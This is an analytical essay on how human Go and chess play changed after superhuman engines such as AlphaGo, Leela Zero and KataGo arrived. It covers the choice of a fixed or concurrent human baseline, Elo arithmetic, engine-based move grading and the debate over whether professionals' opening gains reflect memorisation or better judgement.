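# Human improvement after superhuman game AI, and the choice of a human baseline

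## Crossing dates, human baselines and the machines involved

Computer programs now play chess and Go far better than any person does, and serious players of both games study with them. Chess players began to do so in the late 1970s, with machines much weaker than the best human players. Go professionals began around 2017, with programs that were already very strong. Some measures of human play have gone up since. This makes it harder to say when machines overtook people, because the answer depends on which people the comparison includes, and in particular on whether it includes those who learned part of their game from a machine.

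Go shows the difficulty most clearly. Two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and compete for territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee retired in 2019. In September 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that he and Shin Jin-seo, the current world number one, were as far apart as heaven and earth, and that he would now need a handicap of extra starting stones against Shin. Lee attributed this to AI. According to 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다[AI월드 2026]*, he said Go has shown that people improve quickly as they come to understand the programs.

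Lee's comparison is weak evidence of how strong he used to be, because he was comparing Shin with himself today, after seven years out of competition. But suppose the best player of 2026 would beat the best player of 2016. AlphaGo beat Lee, and nobody knows whether the same version would beat Shin, because DeepMind never released the program. If Shin would win, then AlphaGo in 2016 was stronger than the best player of its day but weaker than a person can become, and it is unclear whether Lee or Shin marks the top of human skill.

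The best human player may well have improved a good deal in ten years, but is still clearly a long way behind today's machines. In July 2026 Shin played three games against KataGo, which 정 (2026), in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간 [세계바둑산책⑧]*, describes as the strongest Go program. Shin took two handicap stones in each game, a head start that 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts at about 17 points. Lee had no head start in 2016. Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. Shin lost the first game and won the other two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points, a result that surprised people in the Go world, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

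### The human range and its ceiling

The *human range* in a task is the span of skill from a beginner to the best human performer. The *human ceiling* is the top of that range, the best human performance one chooses to count. A machine is *superhuman* when it is stronger than the best human, even if it is not perfect. The *crossing date* is when the best machine first exceeds the human ceiling.

A *baseline* is the human performance to which we compare a machine. A *fixed baseline* uses people's performance from before strong AI was available for the task and stays the same afterwards. A *concurrent baseline* uses people's performance at the time of the comparison, including whatever they have learned from AI by then. Both measure people playing unaided. Professional Go players may not consult a program during a match, so a concurrent baseline includes what Shin remembers and understands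 from years of study with engines, but no engine help during play.

In March 2016, the best Go player alive and the best player not influenced by AI were the same person, because professionals in general did not yet have access to a strong program. The two baselines differ later if human play keeps improving and someone asks whether the 2016 machine had really passed what people can do.

Chess players practised with computers for decades while the computers caught up, so computers could have changed human play before the crossing. A fixed baseline for chess therefore requires choosing which year counts as "before", whereas Go has a fairly natural one. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the chess crossing to 2006 and says that chess AI has probably raised the highest human rating on record. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range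 in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the Go crossing to 2017.

### Elo ratings

Most claims about who is stronger than whom rest on *Elo ratings*, numbers that organisers update from game results. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them, with a win counting 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If player A's rating exceeds player B's by D points, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

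For a 200-point gap, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316. The stronger player's expected score is therefore E = 1/1.316, or about 0.76 points per game. Over a hundred games, that is roughly 76 points, from any mixture of wins and draws. Equal players have an expected score of 0.5 each. At a gap of 1,000 points, the weaker player can expect about one point in 300 games.

After each game the rating moves towards the result:

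new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is the actual score, and K sets how far one game can shift the rating. With K = 10, a player rated 200 points above the opponent gains 2.4 points for a win, loses 2.6 for a draw and loses 7.6 for a defeat. If the player keeps scoring 76 per cent against such opponents, the gains and losses cancel and the rating does not change.

The formula uses only D, the difference between the two players' ratings. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) points out that a player rated 2400 has the same expected score against a 2200 as an 1800 has against a 1600, and that adding the same amount to everyone's rating would change no prediction. The zero point of the scale is a convention. The best Go players have ratings around 3,800 on the scale used in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*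 (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), and the highest chess rating any human has reached is 2882, but this does not mean that Go players are better at their game than chess players are at theirs. For the same reason, one can compare a machine's rating with a person's only if enough games connect machines and people.

The formula can also convert a score to a rating gap: D = 400 × log₁₀(E/(1−E)). AlphaGo's 4–1 win is a score of 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of about 240 points. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with a score of 3½ out of 6, which corresponds to a gap of just under 60 points.

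These figures deserve little trust because the matches were so short. Had Kasparov won the last game in 1997, he would have won the match by the same margin he lost it by. A program exactly as good as Lee would win at least four of five games about 19% of the time (6/32). Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, lost 0–3 to a later AlphaGo in 2017, and a clean sweep gives no finite gap. Beating the champion is therefore a poor definition of the crossing date. AI Impacts makes this point about Deep Blue and instead uses the date when machine ratings passed human ones, which is nine years later.

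### How an engine grades a human move

An *engine* is a program that plays a board game and evaluates positions and moves. It looks ahead through possible continuations, assigns a value to the positions it reaches, and works back to find the move that leads to the best value. Engines get these values in different ways. Stockfish, a free chess engine, used to calculate them with a formula built on concepts that experts wrote in by hand. Since version 12, it has mainly used a neural network that its developers trained on the evaluations of millions of positions.

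Chess engines usually give the value in *centipawns*, hundredths of a pawn. An evaluation of +100 means White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn. Go engines usually give a *win rate*, an estimate of the chance of winning from a position or after a particular move.

Either number lets a researcher grade a move that a person made, even decades ago. For each position in the game record, the engine finds its best move and calculates the value of the position after that move and after the human's move. The grade is the difference between the two values. If the engine's choice in a Go position keeps a win rate of 52 per cent and the human's move leaves 49.5, the human's move loses 2.5 percentage points. If the best move in a chess position is worth +40 and the player's move leaves −10, the *centipawn loss* is 50. The average loss over many moves measures *move quality*, meaning how close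 a player comes to the engine's best move, and is zero for a player who always finds that move.

Elo's main weakness is that it compares players only with one another. But researchers can use an engine to score games from 1950 and 2020 by the same standard, provided they keep the same version and settings throughout. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) applies this method to more than 5.8 million moves by Go professionals between 1950 and 2021.

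The engine has to be much stronger than the people it grades, so a good measure of human play became possible only after machines had surpassed human players. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) argues that a program at human level could not detect human improvement. The program's own choice is the standard, so when a person finds a better move, the subtraction will normally count the difference as an error. Players who had overtaken such a program could even seem to get worse.

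These grades need careful reading. A win rate describes what would happen if both sides kept playing at about the engine's level. Shin's two extra stones gave him a 99 per cent win rate at the start of the last game against KataGo, but he had lost the first game with the same two stones. A win rate also hardly moves once a game is decided, so it barely registers a clumsy move by a player who is far ahead. Centipawns can exaggerate such a mistake, because the evaluation in a won position can drop by several pawns without endangering the win. And since the grade measures closeness to an engine's choice, a player who has memorised the engine's usual opening moves will score well on them even without understanding them.

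### When machines won, and when players could use them

People can learn from a machine only if they can use it, and most of the programs that made the news were not available to players. The table gives the main dates in both games.

| Date | Machine | What happened | Could players study with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Home chess computers | Western European players gain access; Soviet players follow from 1989 | Yes, but the machines were weaker than the best players |
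| May 1997 | Deep Blue (chess) | Beats Kasparov 3½–2½ | No |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 (chess) | Its rating passes the highest human rating, by AI Impacts' reckoning | Yes, on a home computer |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo (Go) | Beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | No, DeepMind published only a paper |
| February 2017 | Leela (Go) | An update adopts the kind of learning algorithm behind AlphaGo | Yes |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo, later version | Beats Ke Jie 3–0 | No |
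| Later in 2017 | Leela Zero (Go) | An open program follows the published design of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor | Yes |
| December 2017 | AlphaZero (chess and other games) | DeepMind reports superhuman chess from a program that taught itself | No |
| 2019 | KataGo (Go) | First public release | Yes |
| September 2020 | Stockfish 12 (chess) | Adds a neural network | Yes, free and on ordinary processors |

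In Go the wait was eleven months, and it began with a surprise. Fortune (2016) reported during the match with Lee that, until AlphaGo beat a European champion in 2015, experts had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. Lee had expected to win all five games. Earlier Go programs played like amateurs, and professionals could learn little from them, so the record of human play up to 2016 is a clean baseline.

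From March 2016 to February 2017 professionals could replay AlphaGo's published games and copy its moves, but they could not set up their own positions and see the win rate of each candidate move. Leela let them do that. Choi and colleagues describe it as the first public program to outperform the best human, which is the only evidence cited here of its strength in February 2017. Its successors were undoubtedly strong. The Korean national team trained with Leela Zero, and Shin said in 2019 that he had been using a Go program since 2017 to see its suggestions and to predict opponents' opening moves.

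Chess has no comparable single date. Deep Blue was a purpose-built machine that IBM never released, and nine years passed before a program the public could buy overtook the top human rating. DeepMind didn't release AlphaZero either, but from 2018 volunteers used its published method to build an open program.

Stockfish 12 took its type of network from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It was 130 Elo points stronger than version 11 (Doggers, *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*). By the Elo formula, that is an expected score of about 0.68 against the older engine, which was already far beyond any human. Stockfish 12 was free to download, but Lichess, a website where many players analyse their games, did not offer it until three months after its release.

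Researchers measuring AI's effect on human play therefore have to choose a starting date, and they have chosen different ones. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* uses 15 March 2016, the last day of Lee's match. Choi and colleagues use February 2017. Both studies find that professional moves improved afterwards. However, a release date marks only when players could begin studying with a program, and Choi and colleagues had no record of which professionals used the programs or how much. The players in their data ranked about 280th in the world on average, far below the best players, whose level determines a crossing date.

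## Professional Go moves graded by an engine, before and after AlphaGo

The longest series of graded human moves covers professional Go from 1950 to 2021. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim, Bas van Opheusden and Thomas Griffiths built it from a commercial archive of professional games for *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They started in 1950 because the modern rules of Go date from that year, according to Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*. KataGo graded 5,857,513 moves, or a little under 100,000 games at 60 moves a game.

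The series includes only the first 60 moves of each game, because *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) had found that professionals improved only in the earlier part of the game. A professional game usually lasts a little over 200 moves, so the series covers the opening and the early middle game. It also pools professionals of all ranks, so the results describe the average professional and give only indirect evidence about the champions who set the upper limit of human play.

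### The Decision Quality Index

The authors score each move with a *Decision Quality Index*, or DQI:

DQI = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's best move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's best move would keep a 47 per cent chance of winning and the player's own choice leaves 44.8 per cent, the choice lowers the win rate by 2.2 percentage points, so its DQI is 100 − 2.2 = 97.8. A player in a losing position can still score 100 by finding the best move, even if that move keeps only an 8 per cent chance of winning. KataGo ran 10,000 simulations for each decision, 58 billion in total.

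The study estimated how far each year stood above or below 1950, using the median DQI of each player's moves in each year. The estimate gives every player a separate constant, so that a year does not look good merely because strong players played many games in it. Kowatek's *Humans have improved at Go since AIs have become best*, a repost of a New Scientist report, gives yearly figures between about −0.2 and 0.2 from 1950 to 2015, and above 0.7 after the strong programs arrived. These are percentage points of win rate per move, relative to 1950.

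Shin, Griffiths and colleagues had expected more progress before AI. They noticed one small exception in the first ten moves, where quality seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then fallen again. They suggest that players may have found better openings at that time but dropped them because they could not tell how good the openings were.

The flat stretch does not establish that Go professionals failed to improve for 66 years. Because every player has a separate constant, the yearly figures mostly measure whether the same people played better in one year than in another. If each new generation of professionals played openings slightly better than the last, but nobody improved after turning professional, the players' constants would account for all of that progress and the yearly line would still be flat. The best human play may therefore have been improving slowly before any machine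 helped. The later rise is more convincing for the same reason. A stronger generation replacing a weaker one could not produce it, so people who were already playing must have improved.

### New moves and better moves

The same researchers also tested whether professionals had become more adventurous. For each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the archive. If an earlier game began with the same nine moves but none began with the same ten, the novel move is move 10. The *Novelty Index* is 60 minus the number of the novel move, so this game scores 50. A game whose novel move is move 6 scores 54.

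More than half of all novel moves come before move 10, and by move 21 the sequence is new in 99 per cent of games. The index drifted downwards over the decades, as one would expect when the stock of earlier games keeps growing and each new game takes longer to depart from earlier play. It then jumped after 2016–17.

A regression then estimates a move's DQI from whether it was played before or after superhuman AI arrived, whether it was the novel move of its game, and the interaction between the two, controlling for the player and the move number. The coefficients are 0.598 for moves played after AI, −0.608 for novel moves and 0.515 for the interaction. Adding the coefficients that apply to each kind of move gives the following averages, with ordinary moves before AI set to zero.

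| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The novel move of the game | −0.608 | +0.505 | +1.113 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.598 | +0.598 |

Before AlphaGo, novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, they were only 0.09 points worse. Novel moves had improved more but were still worse, so Scientific American was not quite right to report that they had come to contribute more to decision quality than known ones.

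These figures do not show that novelty caused the improvement. Each game has only one novel move among its first 60, so novel moves directly account for only about 3 per cent of the overall rise (1.113 ÷ 60, out of roughly 0.61). The "other moves" are not all familiar either, because every move after the novel one belongs to a sequence nobody had played before. Leaving the known sequences early might have led players into positions where they chose better moves, but the regression does not test that. The paper suggests only that novelty may have helped. Whether players understood the new moves or had memorised them is a separate dispute.

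### A closer look at 2015 to 2019

Choi and colleagues studied a much shorter period with a different engine, Leela Zero. They graded the first thirty moves, fifteen by each player, in 24,973 games between 1,241 professionals. Before February 2017, when Leela's update came out, professionals lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of win rate per move. Afterwards they lost 0.756 points less per move, an improvement of 30.5 per cent.

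The 0.756 estimate is an average over almost three years in which players kept improving. When the effect is allowed to vary over time, the estimates show almost no trend before the release (0.007 points a quarter) and an additional 0.116 points a quarter after it. By those estimates, professionals were about 0.2 points above the old trend in the spring of 2017 and about 1.3 points above it by the end of 2019.

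Players also picked Leela Zero's first choice more often after the release, and more of their moves fell within its top three or top five. This is what one would expect if they were learning from such programs. But many of these professionals trained with Leela Zero, which weakens the grading, because some of the narrowing gap could come from players picking up one program's preferences. Grading with KataGo also shows an improvement. This is only partly reassuring, since both programs learned Go by playing against themselves and may share some of those preferences.

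Choi and colleagues also report that errors fell by 33.7 per cent and that the largest single drop in win rate in a game shrank by 21.9 per cent. They count a move as an error if it leaves the player's win rate at least ten points lower than it was after that player's previous move. They describe the second figure as covering all the moves in a game, but the numbers fit only the first thirty. The data contain 749,190 moves, which is exactly 30 times 24,973. The average largest drop is 5.66 points, which is too small for a whole game. In the Korean games that Shin, Kim and Kim graded from start to finish, the average move lost 3.5 points and a quarter of all moves lost more than 4.5. Both results are therefore about openings. A player made one such error in about six openings before the release and one in nine afterwards.

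Game results in the same data suggest that an improvement of 0.756 points a move is worth about two extra wins in a hundred games, or 14 Elo points, since players won 2.6 percentage points more often when their opening moves averaged one point better. This estimate is rough and probably somewhat low, because the grade of a single opening is a noisy measure of how well someone plays openings. Adding up the engine's grades gives a far larger benefit. Over fifteen moves, the improvement comes to about 11 points of win rate, so a player who had improved by that much would reach move 30 with a win rate of about 61 per cent, instead of 50, against an opponent who had not improved. But this assumes that both sides then play at about the engine's level, and people make much larger mistakes later on.

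In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the blogger tuesdaybornwhale, a competitive Go player who practises with AI, argues that the data of Shin, Griffiths and colleagues point to a minimal effect on human performance. If only openings changed, "minimal" seems a fair description of the effect on results between professionals, but it understates the change in the openings, where professionals reduced the losses from their moves by almost a third.

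### When the improvement began

Professionals could not use strong programs until some time after AlphaGo's victory. This gap helps to separate the effect of seeing a superhuman player from the effect of having access to one. Shin, Kim and Kim compared three periods: January 2014 to AlphaGo's victory, the victory to the release of Leela Zero on 25 October 2017, and the release to March 2020. They used Leela Zero to grade 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals, all from complete games.

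*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, an earlier version of the work, tested its measure on a known case of cheating. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional used an AI program during an online match, which she later admitted. Over her first 50 moves in that game she lost an average of 1.02 points of win rate per move, against 2.35 in her 51 other professional games. The medians were much closer, at 0.60 and 0.75. The program mostly helped her avoid occasional bad moves and changed her typical move much less. The yearly figures in the 71-year series are based on medians, so they may miss some of the benefit of making fewer blunders.

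The average loss per move barely changed after AlphaGo's victory. It fell clearly after Leela Zero's release, but only in each player's first 50 moves, or roughly the first hundred moves of the game. From each player's 51st move to the 140th, the curves for 2014–16 and 2017–20 coincide.

Professionals lose the most through mistakes around their own moves 31 to 60. The paper's explanation is that the stones are too far apart at first to affect one another much, then fighting makes good moves hard to find, and later few sensible moves are left. The improvement stopped at move 50, so it covered about two thirds of this hardest phase. Professionals' play did not change in the rest of the middle game, where they still had a lot to gain.

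The paper also compared the same players with themselves month by month. Most months before Leela Zero's release showed no statistically significant change, while most months afterward did. Korean players doing military service, who had little access to the programs, showed no comparable improvement.

Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning and not from its moves alone. Professionals replaying AlphaGo's games had to guess the reasons for its moves. Leela Zero also showed the continuation it expected after each candidate move, so a player who suspected that a reply would refute the move could play that reply and see what happened.

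The essayist Henrik Karlsson doubts that players improved by studying the programs' reasoning. His impression from online forums is that players mostly use the analysis tools to find the moves where their win rate suddenly dropped. He suggests that the real benefit may have been the huge number of strong moves that an open program lets people take in without relying on verbal rules of thumb. The forum users are mostly amateurs, so his impression is weak evidence about professionals. The timing cannot settle the question, because Leela Zero made both the reasoning and the large supply of moves available on the same day.

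The date of the improvement is also uncertain. Choi and colleagues put the break in February 2017, eight months before Leela Zero, and describe the improvement as immediate. Their own estimates suggest a slower start, with a gain of about 0.2 points in the first quarter and most of the improvement coming later. This is compatible with a small effect from Leela and a larger one from Leela Zero and the tools that followed it, but also with players needing a year or so to absorb what they had seen in AlphaGo's games. A weak program does not seem to have been enough to improve play. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, which was rated just under 2,000 when the best players were rated around 3,800.

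The exact month chosen for a fixed human baseline in Go makes little difference, because the average professional's moves had barely improved by the end of 2016.

### What the average leaves open about champions

Karlsson originally concluded from the graph of Shin, Griffiths and colleagues that, within a few years, the weakest professionals were better than the strongest had been before AI. That would mean the human ceiling had risen enormously. He added a correction after another writer, Gwern, pointed out the mistake. The band around the line in the graph shows the uncertainty in the average, not how much players differ from one another. It is narrow because the average rests on so many moves. Similarly, the average mark in a national exam can be known to within a tenth of a point even when candidates' marks are fifty points apart.

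The essay contains a second slip, which Karlsson did not correct. He says that about 40 per cent of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised from AI. In the article, 40 per cent is the share of all human moves over the 71 years that matched KataGo's choice, not a share of the improvement.

Choi and colleagues' data allow a rough check of Karlsson's original claim. In their data, a player ranked 1,000 places higher in the world loses only about 0.85 points less per move in the opening. The average player in the data ranked about 280th, which implies a gap of 0.24 points between that player and the world number one. The average improvement after February 2017 is three times as large. If the relation holds all the way to the top of the ranking, an ordinary professional in 2019 played better openings, by Leela Zero's grades, than the best player in the world in 2015.

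Opening grades are useful for detecting learning from AI, but they are a poor way to rank players, so they don't show that the ordinary professional would have beaten the champion. If the best player and the 280th differ by only a quarter of a point per move in the opening, the best player must be winning most games somewhere else, presumably in the later fighting, where Shin, Kim and Kim found no improvement. A 30 per cent fall in the average loss doesn't measure how much the best human play has improved.

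Choi and colleagues report that the top tenth of their 1,241 players improved too, but that group is still more than a hundred people. There is hardly any evidence about the very best players. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports that 37.5 per cent of Shin Jin-seo's moves match AI suggestions, against an average of 28.5 per cent, and that he spends more than ten hours a day with AI. The newspaper does not say which engine was used or which part of the game was counted, and gives no figure for a champion before AI. The figures suggest that Shin Jin-seo plays more like the engines than his rivals do. The 37.5 per cent figure can't be compared with the 40 per cent reported by Shin, Griffiths and colleagues, who counted only the first 60 moves.

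### Since 2021

The graded series stop at the end of 2019, in March 2020 and in 2021. At the end of 2019 professionals were still losing about 1.2 points per opening move. At the pace of improvement Choi and colleagues measured, 0.12 points a quarter, they would have matched Leela Zero by the middle of 2022. That pace cannot have lasted much longer, but it is not clear where the curve flattened.

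Two studies from 2026 use more recent professional games, although neither mainly measures move quality. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) tracks what it calls strategic tension in games from 1980 to 2026. It treats each position as a network of groups of stones and contested areas. KataGo forecasts who will end up owning each part of the board, and the researchers place one extra stone at random, many times over, and record how the forecasts change. Two parts of the board are strongly linked if their forecasts tend to shift together. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. It is high when many parts of the board depend on one another, so that a player cannot settle one fight without disturbing the rest.

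Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has since settled above its old level. It does not measure skill, since beginners' games have more of it than masters' games. The timing is consistent with professionals having done most of their adapting within about three years of AlphaGo's victory and having kept the new style. But professional Go was already changing eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues note that this earlier change coincided with the first reasonably good Go programs, such as Crazy Stone, though their only evidence of a connection is the timing. A change in how professionals play after 2016 is therefore not necessarily due to AlphaGo and its successors.

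Cerioli and colleagues also found that, in balanced positions, people make more errors as fights accumulate through the late middle game, while the engines' error rates seem to stay low throughout. The researchers cautiously infer that professionals have learned to play more complex positions but still find them hard to handle.

The other study, *Matilda* (2026), compares professional games from 2014–15 with games from 2025. It builds a program that predicts which move a person will play, starting from a version of KataGo that imitates humans, and measures how much the predictions improve when the program is also given the results of a full KataGo search. The search improved predictions of professionals' moves in both periods, by amounts that were statistically indistinguishable. If professionals played the engine's choice far more often in 2025 than in 2014, the search might be expected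 to help more with the 2025 games. However, the imitating network takes the era of a game into account, so it may already have captured the change without the search. With only about 40,000 professional decisions to train on, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

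## Whether Go players judge better or remember more

Go professionals could have improved their openings after 2017 by memorising the engines' preferred sequences, by getting better at working out where to play, or both. The grades don't distinguish these cases, because a memorised move scores the same as one the player worked out during the game.

Whether Go players judge better or just remember more matters a good deal for the human ceiling. A memorised opening helps only until the game leaves it, after which the player is no stronger than before. Better judgement would also help in positions that nobody has studied.

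Some learning falls between memory and judgement. In *AI makes humans better*, a discussion on a Go forum, Knotwilg describes picking up rules of thumb such as "avoid slow connections" from engine reviews of their own games. For example, at move 89 of one game, far beyond anything a player could have memorised, Knotwilg had to choose between attacking a stone from the far side and keeping a distance. Keeping a distance is the usual answer, but engine reviews had taught Knotwilg to recognise when the attack is better. Knotwilg is an amateur and doesn't know whether professionals learn this way.

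### The tests for memorisation

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* reports several tests of whether professionals had simply memorised engine moves. It concludes that memorisation can't fully explain their improvement. That conclusion still allows memorisation to explain most of it. The competitive player tuesdaybornwhale finds none of the tests convincing.

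One test covers moves 21 to 60. By then, nearly every game has reached a position not found in the archive, so players could hardly have memorised the best move for the whole board. Move quality rose in this part of the game too, although the article reports this only for moves 21 to 50.

The blogger replies that Go players memorise *joseki*, standard sequences of moves in one corner or along one side, rather than whole boards. Early in the game these areas are far apart and hardly affect one another, so a board can be new even when every part of it is familiar. If players knew just 20 sequences for a corner, the four corners would give 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations, more than the number of games in the archive, even before counting different move orders. In one practice game the blogger describes, the position at move 7 no longer matched any game in a database of 80,000, but through move 36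 both players had made only moves they already knew in their local setting. In a typical tournament game, the blogger makes no more than five to ten real decisions before move 60.

As I read the sources, this would be the decisive objection to the test, but it does not show that the whole gain comes from memory.

A player still has to choose the sequence that suits the stones elsewhere on the board, and some of the improvement may come from choosing better.

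Another test drops the human moves that match KataGo's first choice, about 40 per cent of the total. The remaining moves improved by a similar amount, which shouldn't happen if players had only learned to reproduce the engine's best moves. But according to the blogger, early in a game there are usually more than ten moves that engines and people rate about equally, and experts know many of them. Suppose a player used to choose a move that lowered their win rate by 2 percentage points, and has now memorised the engine's second choice, which lowers it by 0.2. The new move doesn't match the first choice, so it stays in the test and counts as improvement without memorisation.

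Many professionals trained with Leela Zero, whose first choice will sometimes be KataGo's second or third. Removing only KataGo's first choices therefore also leaves some memorised moves in the data.

Choi and colleagues report that after February 2017, younger professionals increased their use of Leela Zero's first choice by 3.1 percentage points more than older ones did, but their use of its top five choices together by only 1.8 points more. The top five include the first choice, so younger players' use of the second to fifth choices must have fallen relative to older players'. This looks like people learning the top recommendation, and it is weaker support for the blogger's point about near-equal moves than the difference between engines is.

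Shin, Griffiths and colleagues also examined how players reply when an opponent departs from the engine's line. These replies improved too, although a player who has memorised only that line should have nothing prepared. The blogger answers that the opponent often plays another well-known move, for which the player also has a reply ready.

The article's own illustration supports the blogger. Its first four moves put a stone in each of the four corners. The third move departs from the engine's choice, and the supposedly unprepared reply takes the last empty corner, which is one of the most familiar moves in Go. Such early departures must be common. If each move had a 40 per cent chance of matching the engine, only about one game in a hundred would still match it after five moves (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). Even with a 70 per cent chance, only about three in a hundred would match it for ten moves.

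The remaining tests concern novelty. New sequences came earlier in games after 2016–17 even when the researchers counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice. They then had an engine play itself to generate 600,000 moves and inserted these in the archive just before superhuman AI arrived, so that any sequence players had copied whole from such games would no longer count as new. When they recounted, the trend had hardly changed.

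At 60 moves a game, 600,000 moves make 10,000 games, about a tenth as many as in the human archive and far too few to cover the ways of combining even 20 corner sequences. A player could therefore have copied every corner from an engine and still produced a "novel" game. The test makes it unlikely that professionals were reproducing whole engine games, but few Go players would have expected them to.

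Two broader studies fit the idea of copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a replay of 300 years of human games, in which agreement with a program like AlphaGo Zero rose steeply from 2017. It suggests that people copied the program's solutions and kept using them. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers 31,559 human games from 2016 to 2024. Cerioli and colleagues summarise Beheim's finding as rapid change in openings soon after AlphaGo, followed by stability. Players could have produced that pattern by adopting new standard openings, or by quickly learning some general lessons and then finding the remaining ones harder to learn.

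The blogger's objections show that the tests can't rule out local memorisation, but not that memorisation accounts for the whole gain. The estimate of five to ten real decisions comes from one player's experience.

### Where in the game the improvement ends

The blogger's main argument for memorisation is that the improvement disappears after move 60. If professionals had understood the engines' moves, they should also play better later on, when most games are decided.

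A footnote to the 2023 article gives the figure of 60, citing Shin, Kim and Kim. But their study counts each player's moves separately, so the gain it found in a player's first 50 moves lasted until about move 100 of the game, nearly halfway through an average game.

This weakens the blogger's argument. By the blogger's own account, local positions become more complex and connected between moves 60 and 100, and memorized corner sequences should help less. Better play there suggests that professionals learned something more general, perhaps rules of thumb like Knotwilg's. The improvement could also come partly from the opening, if it led to kinds of position that players had studied with an engine.

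The blogger is probably right that most games are decided later. Cerioli and colleagues studied 200 professional games played since 2016. All were still open at move 35, with both players' win rates between 10 and 90 per cent. The study counted a move as an error if it was more than three points of territory worse than KataGo's choice. While the result was still open, professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but they made errors on about 5 to 10 per cent of moves between 80 and 150, and on nearly 15 per cent between 170 and 190. The study has no matching error counts for games before 2016, so it can't show whether play later in the game has improved.

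Researchers disagree about why the later gain is so small. Choi and colleagues suggest that positions become less uncertain as the board fills, which leaves less to learn from an engine. That is hard to reconcile with the rising error rates. Shin, Kim and Kim suggest instead that the middle game is too complex and varies too much between games for players to learn much from studying it. This seems more plausible. Their data also end in March 2020, less than two and a half years after Leela Zero's release, and improving judgement may take longer than memorising an opening.

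### What a point of territory does to the win rate

Comparisons between early and late moves depend on win rates, which are a distorted measure. White receives extra points, called *komi*, to make up for Black's first move. On an empty board, the blogger's engine gives White a 60 per cent chance of winning with a komi of 7.5 but 44 per cent with 6.5, so one point of territory is worth 16 percentage points at that stage.

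In a decided game it is worth almost nothing. A simple S-shaped curve that fits the blogger's two figures is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.65s))

where w is the win rate and s is the player's lead in points. It gives the following costs for a mistake that loses one point.

| Lead before the mistake | Win rate before | Win rate after | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 58% | 42% | 16 |
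| 3 points | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| 6 points | 98.0% | 96.3% | 1.7 |
| 10 points | 99.85% | 99.71% | 0.14 |

The same mistake lowers the win rate over a hundred times more in the top row than in the bottom row. Since one side usually leads by the later stages, average win-rate losses overstate the importance of early mistakes. The real curve also changes during a game. When only a few small moves remain, even a half-point lead is almost sure to win, so a one-point mistake in a very close game can lower the win rate by nearly 100 percentage points.

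The improvement that Choi and colleagues measured adds up to about 11 percentage points of win probability over a player's first fifteen moves. By the blogger's figures, 16 percentage points are worth about one point of territory, so the improvement is worth roughly 0.7 points. Even perfect play in those fifteen moves would have saved the average professional of 2015–16 only about 2.3 points (15 × 2.47 ÷ 16).

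Later errors are much larger than the opening gain. Each player makes about 35 moves between moves 80 and 150, and at the error rates Cerioli and colleagues found, a player in a close game loses at least 5 to 10 points over those moves. This estimate mixes different engines and assumes nearly even positions, but it would have to be too high by a large factor for the opening gain to matter much in comparison.

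The blogger accepts that win rates are less of a problem when comparing moves from the same stage of the game, as Shin, Kim and Kim did. Some distortion could remain. If both players now make fewer mistakes in the opening, their games should be slightly closer when the fighting starts, and the same mistake will lower the win rate more. Professionals also play more complex positions than they did before 2016, so an unchanged average loss could mean that they are handling harder problems equally well. The matching curves after move 100 are therefore good evidence against a large improvement in later play, but not against a small one.

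### How much of the gain comes after move 30

Choi and colleagues also measured how much more younger professionals improved than older ones over longer stretches of the game, up to move 180. The difference was 0.203 percentage points per move over moves 1–30 and 0.050 over moves 1–180. The second figure averages the same 30 opening moves with 150 later ones, which would shrink it in any case, so the drop doesn't show that the benefit almost vanished.

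If younger players had gained nothing extra after move 30, the average over 180 moves would have been

0.203 × 30 / 180 = 0.034

The actual figure is 0.050. The extra gain on each later move is therefore

(180 × 0.050 − 30 × 0.203) / 150 = (9.00 − 6.09) / 150 ≈ 0.02

The gain on each later move is about a tenth of the gain on an opening move, but there are five times as many later moves, so together they contribute about a third of the total gain.

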